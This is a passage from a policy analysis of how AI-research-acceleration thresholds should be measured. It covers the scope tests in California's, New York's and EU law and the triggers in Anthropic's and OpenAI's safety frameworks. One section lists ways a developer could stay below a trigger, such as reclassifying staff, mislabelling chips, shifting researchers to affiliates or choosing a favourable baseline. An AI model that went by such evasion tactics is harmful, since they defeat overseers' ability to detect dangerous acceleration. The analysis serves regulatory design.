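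Spending is even easier to distort, because pay for the most sought-after researchers has become so high. According to Kabir, Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year. Spread evenly over five years, such a package would cost $200 million a year, nearly half MiniMax's annual rate of total spending in 2025, based on Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts. A small developer could never afford that offer, but it may have to pay more to keep its own best people once others receive similar offers.

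Differences in pay also make it risky to classify small developers as compute-rich or talent-rich from their budgets. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, MiniMax spent about $3.00 on research compute for every dollar on staff and Z.ai spent $2.50, while Anthropic spent at least $1.40. The two Chinese companies may be more compute-rich, or they may only pay their researchers less, which would raise the ratio even if each researcher had no more compute.

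## Which denominator suits a regulatory threshold

A threshold in an AI rule can determine which developers the rule covers (a scope threshold) or when a covered developer must act, for example by tightening security, because a measurement has exceeded a set level (a trigger threshold). The main laws on frontier AI set the scope but contain no trigger for research acceleration, so the companies have written those triggers themselves.

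An acceleration figure would be a poor test of which developers a law should cover. It would include a startup whose ten researchers had doubled their output but miss a large developer whose research was fast but not speeding up. Small developers' figures also vary a lot by chance, so a startup could come under the law one year and drop out the next.

### Scope tests in California, New York and the EU

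California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's full duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers of these models who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two numbers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced that spending test with a revenue test.

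The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it has no revenue test. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold for reasons such as its benchmark results or number of users.

All of these tests use absolute amounts of compute or money rather than ratios, so they exclude small developers almost automatically. At the utilization rates Denain and Wu assume, 10^26 operations would take 80 to 190 million hours on H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost $160 million to $380 million. By comparison, MiniMax spent $142 million on all its research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

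Absolute compute limits become less accurate as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be below the American limit but still above the European one. Lawmakers expected this, so California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change its limit without a new act of parliament.

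Two other gaps matter more for a rule about acceleration. A lab that is funded by investors and sells nothing can avoid the $500 million revenue test, even if it uses its models entirely to speed up its own research. The compute tests count only the compute that went into a single model, while most research compute goes to experiments. A threshold based on a developer's total research compute per year would close both gaps, but companies would have to disclose more than they do now.

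### Triggers in company policies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53's in other frameworks, so ignoring the trigger described here would not necessarily break state law.

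Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5", which is a test of research per dollar. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year, on the natural reading the AI could cost up to $5 billion a year and still cross the threshold.

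The second way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities. The policy compares this rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

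The main measure therefore divides progress only by time, and the attribution condition is meant to remove the effect of other inputs. The earlier version 3.0 was ambiguous about the denominator. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that readers could have taken it to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic meant the first. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling every researcher's productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3x, and doubling the rate of overall progress requires making researchers about 5.3x as productive.

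OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses a per-researcher measure for one of its triggers. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Hiring more researchers doesn't dilute this measure, because it compares each researcher with an unassisted one.

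OpenAI's wording for its "High" level doesn't give a number. An assistant who got as much done as the researcher would at most double what the researcher produces alone, and would probably add less, since the two would have to coordinate. On that reading, the "High" level would be reached well before Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI's next level, "Critical", is more like Anthropic's rule. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the calendar time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold pace would require an uplift of about 34x, slightly beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

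| Trigger | What it requires | Implied denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | AI can replace all researchers at up to five times the cost | Spending |
| Anthropic, second route | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Time, with staff and compute removed |
| OpenAI, "High" | The equivalent of an engineer assistant for every researcher | Researchers |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (one route) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Time |

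### How Anthropic's trigger worked in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. The August Risk Report still put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident in this assessment than before.

The private version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, whose own calculation had given 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

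"Less than 2" was accurate, but a 1.5% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR's later estimate of the pace is 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, and a rough calculation from those figures gives a 40% to 50% chance that the true pace is above 2x. That evidence would trigger a rule that required a developer to rule out a doubling, but not one that required proof of a doubling. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be about the pace.

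People who accept the same evidence also disagree about whether it satisfies the rule. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July 15, although METR found it plausible that Anthropic had.

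The attribution condition was also hard to apply. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Suppose new training methods raise a developer's pace from 15 index points a year to 30, but the pace would now fall back to 15 without AI. A rule needs to specify whether that acceleration counts as attributable to AI.

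In its first securities filing that autumn, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a further amendment on November 10, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

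One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model, while the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

Including expectations makes the rule more useful as a warning. A benchmark trend reveals faster research only after the research has produced a better model, and by then the developer may be using that model to build the next one. But expectations are harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them.

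How much evidence a threshold should require also depends on the consequences of wrongly concluding that it has been crossed. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review, but not a slowdown. The policy makes stronger recommendations for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone. Anthropic's planned precautions would be worth taking even if the odds that progress had doubled were fairly low, while a rule that stopped training would need stronger evidence.

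### Whether extra compute should count

Kwa argues that a 2x rule can let research speed up far more than twofold if it leaves out compute. In Kwa's example of 8x compute and a 3.52x uplift, research effort grows by:

3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 ≈ 2.0 × 2.55 ≈ 5.1

An AI-only rule measures the first factor, so it triggers only at this point. If the rule requires overall progress to double, rather than research speed, the uplift must reach about 5.3x, at which point research effort is about 6.4 times as high.

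The best reply is that most of this compute growth is normal. At Kwa's rate of 3x a year, compute grows 9x in two years, so 8x is slightly below the current trend. If compute grew about that fast during the baseline period, that growth only made up for new ideas getting harder to find and didn't accelerate progress.

Compute growth of 9x contributes a factor of 9^0.45, or about 2.7. If maintaining the old pace for two years takes that much extra effort, Kwa's 5.1x becomes an acceleration of about 1.9x. An AI-only rule would then trigger at about the right time. This correction assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, but faster progress could use up the easy ones sooner.

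The reply fails if compute grows faster than its old trend. Growth of 27x in two years would multiply research speed by about 4.4 instead of 2.7, making research 1.64 times as fast as the old trend without any help from AI. If AI then doubled that speed, research would be about 3.3 times as fast as the old trend when the AI-only rule triggered. Some of the extra compute could be a response to faster researchers, as Tadepalli argues.

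Anthropic's current wording may or may not prevent this, depending on how much compute growth its baseline includes. The wording requires a doubling of total progress and only a "substantial" contribution from AI, which is easier to satisfy than an AI-only doubling. But one of its two baselines is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. If Anthropic includes all its new compute in that expectation, the baseline in this example rises to 1.64x, which puts the trigger at 3.3x again. If it includes only the old trend in compute, the trigger could come at 2x. A regulator adopting the rule should specify how much compute growth to include.

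AI's contribution is still worth measuring separately. A developer that speeds up by buying chips eventually runs into limits on money, power or chip supply. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the next speedup may come more easily. Anthropic's condition about even greater acceleration is aimed at this feedback loop. A single trigger can't cover both the loop and fast total progress well, because each matters even without the other.

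### Matching the measure to the purpose

Researcher uplift is the best of these measures for an early warning, because it rises before overall progress does. The table uses estimates from earlier sections to show when a 2x trigger would have gone off at Anthropic under different measures.

| Measure | Estimate | When it passed 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 2.5x in late 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
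| Researcher uplift, from Kwa's simple formula | 1.6x in late 2025, 2.4x in early 2026 | Early 2026 |
| Research speedup from AI, compute fixed | 1.77x in the second quarter of 2026 | Not by mid-2026 |
| Pace of progress | About 2x in October 2026 | Around October 2026, if at all |
| AI-attributable acceleration | 1.7x in October 2026 | Not by October 2026 |

An uplift trigger would have given at least six months more warning than one based on the pace of progress, but it would have been easier to dispute, since Greenblatt's guess for April was only 1.55x. Code per contributor crossed the threshold even earlier, but it counts wordy and unimportant code, so it is better as a reason to investigate than as a trigger.

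To detect a feedback loop, an evaluator needs to know how much acceleration is attributable to AI and whether it increases with each generation of models. Dividing by a weighted combination of staff and compute comes closest to measuring this, as it did in the example of the compute-rich and talent-rich developers. Because the weights are uncertain, the regulator would do better to require a range of estimates than to write one exponent into law.

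A government that wants to limit how fast society has to adapt should measure progress per unit of time, without also dividing by researchers, compute or dollars, and compare it with a fixed baseline period. A rule that compared each year with the year before would register a doubling in the pace of progress only once. If progress continued at the doubled pace, the figure would return to 1x the next year, although society would still have only half as long to adapt as before the doubling.

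Ratios cause another problem when the covered developers start from different speeds. Suppose a follower goes from 10 index points a year to 22 by copying published methods, while the leader stays at 29. The follower's acceleration figure is 2.2x and the leader's is 1.0x, but the leader is still moving faster. A trigger at, say, 30 points a year for everyone would avoid this, but it would require a capability index that gave comparable scores to every developer's models, including unreleased ones.

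Output per unit of research compute has no obvious use as a regulatory trigger. It falls when a developer's stock of chips grows faster than its output, so a developer close to the threshold could stay below it by buying more chips. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers a regulation covers and for working out what caused an acceleration.

### Ways to stay below the line

Suppose a developer's research output has grown 2.2x with the same inputs, and a trigger applies at 2x. If the rule divides output by an input, the developer could stay below the trigger by making that input appear about 11% larger, which would lower the measured growth to 1.98x.

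If the denominator is researchers, a company with 1,000 of them could lower its measured acceleration by hiring 110 more and giving them little to do at first. This would be expensive, at around $1 million each, but reclassifying 110 product engineers as researchers would cost nothing. If the denominator is compute, the company could label some of the chips that serve customers as research chips. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep errors in compute logs to about 6%, but an error of that size could still hide a true figure of up to 2.12x.

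If spending is the denominator, a developer that gets its chips from a parent company could have the parent charge more for them. If chips make up half of the developer's costs, a 22% price increase would be enough. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this problem in its cost test by valuing training compute at average market prices for cloud computing. A spending trigger could do the same for research compute.

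Moving work to an affiliate is harder to prevent. If 200 of the 1,000 researchers have become 5 times as productive because AI does most of their work, and the other 800 are at 1.5x, the average is 2.2x. If the 200 then move to a new company, the original developer's figure drops to 1.5x. SB 53 already combines the revenue of companies under common control, and a trigger could combine their research in the same way. It would still not cover a partner in which the developer held only a minority stake.

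None of these methods lowers a figure that divides only by time. Extra staff and chips would, if anything, raise it. But a developer could still lower its measured output, for example by putting less effort into benchmark scores. If the rule counted only public models, the developer could also keep its best models internal. According to Brinsa, METR dealt with this at Anthropic by dating unreleased models from when most employees could use them.

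A developer could also raise the trigger by choosing a favorable baseline. Suppose it normally improved by 15 points a year but had one fast period at 18. If it can call that period its fastest sustained rate, the trigger rises from 30 points a year to 36. Anthropic's requirement of three model generations makes this harder, but the developer decides what counts as a generation.

A condition that AI must have caused the speedup is the easiest to evade, because even honest insiders disagree about the cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose the explanation that suited it without falsifying any data.

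### What outsiders can verify

The choice of denominator also determines how much an outsider has to take on trust.

| Denominator | Available outside the company | What an evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Total staff, rough counts of roles | Job duties, contractors, productivity data |
| Research compute | Estimates of chips and total capacity | Job logs and chip conversion ratios |
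| Spending | Published accounts, for some companies | Internal prices and the split between research and products |
| Time only | Scores and release dates of public models | Scores and dates of internal models |
| Time, AI's part only | Very little | Compute history, staff interviews, uplift experiments |

Even a simple staff survey can need checking against the original answers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that the survey summary counted one missing response as negative. It also recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that would show changes earlier.

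Most outside evaluations aren't designed to enforce a threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, along with background data and a few of its own tests. In a similar evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries, but METR approved the final versions.

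The terms of access also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. They report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its larger assessment of acceleration, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

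Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This reduces management's control over who checks its work, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

Chan and colleagues suggest collecting compute data confidentially. A regulator could collect internal model scores and forecasts the same way. It would then publish only its finding and the range of uncertainty, and would have to keep the rest secure.

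### A size test with several triggers

The most workable combination is an absolute scope test followed by several triggers. Total research compute would be the best measure of size, and spending at market prices could serve as a backup for developers that conceal or misclassify their chips. Only developers above the size threshold would have to measure acceleration. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

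A regulator could set separate triggers for covered developers' researcher uplift, total pace and AI-attributable acceleration. A developer that lowers one measure to avoid its trigger may then still set off another. If it hires people to lower its output per researcher, it gets more research done once they are trained, which raises its total pace. If it buys chips and attributes all of the acceleration to them, its AI-attributable figure falls, but its total pace stays high.

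Using several triggers also produces more false alarms if any one of them is enough. If each of three measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 27%. Requiring two of the three to agree lowers it to about 3%, but delays the response or misses more real cases. If each measure has a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration, at least one will detect it 97% of the time, and at least two will 78% of the time. The measures share data and assumptions, so their errors would partly coincide and the benefit of combining them would be smaller.

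More burdensome requirements could depend on more measures crossing their thresholds. One measure could be enough to require confidential reporting and an outside assessment. Stricter security or a delay before training the next model could require two, or one far above its threshold. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

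A regulator would still have to decide who maintains the capability index, how often developers report and what happens when the estimates conflict. Annual reporting would be too slow for a developer whose code per person more than doubled in one quarter. Quarterly reports would arrive sooner but cover few new models, so the regulator would often have to act on staff data and forecasts before the benchmark trend was clear.
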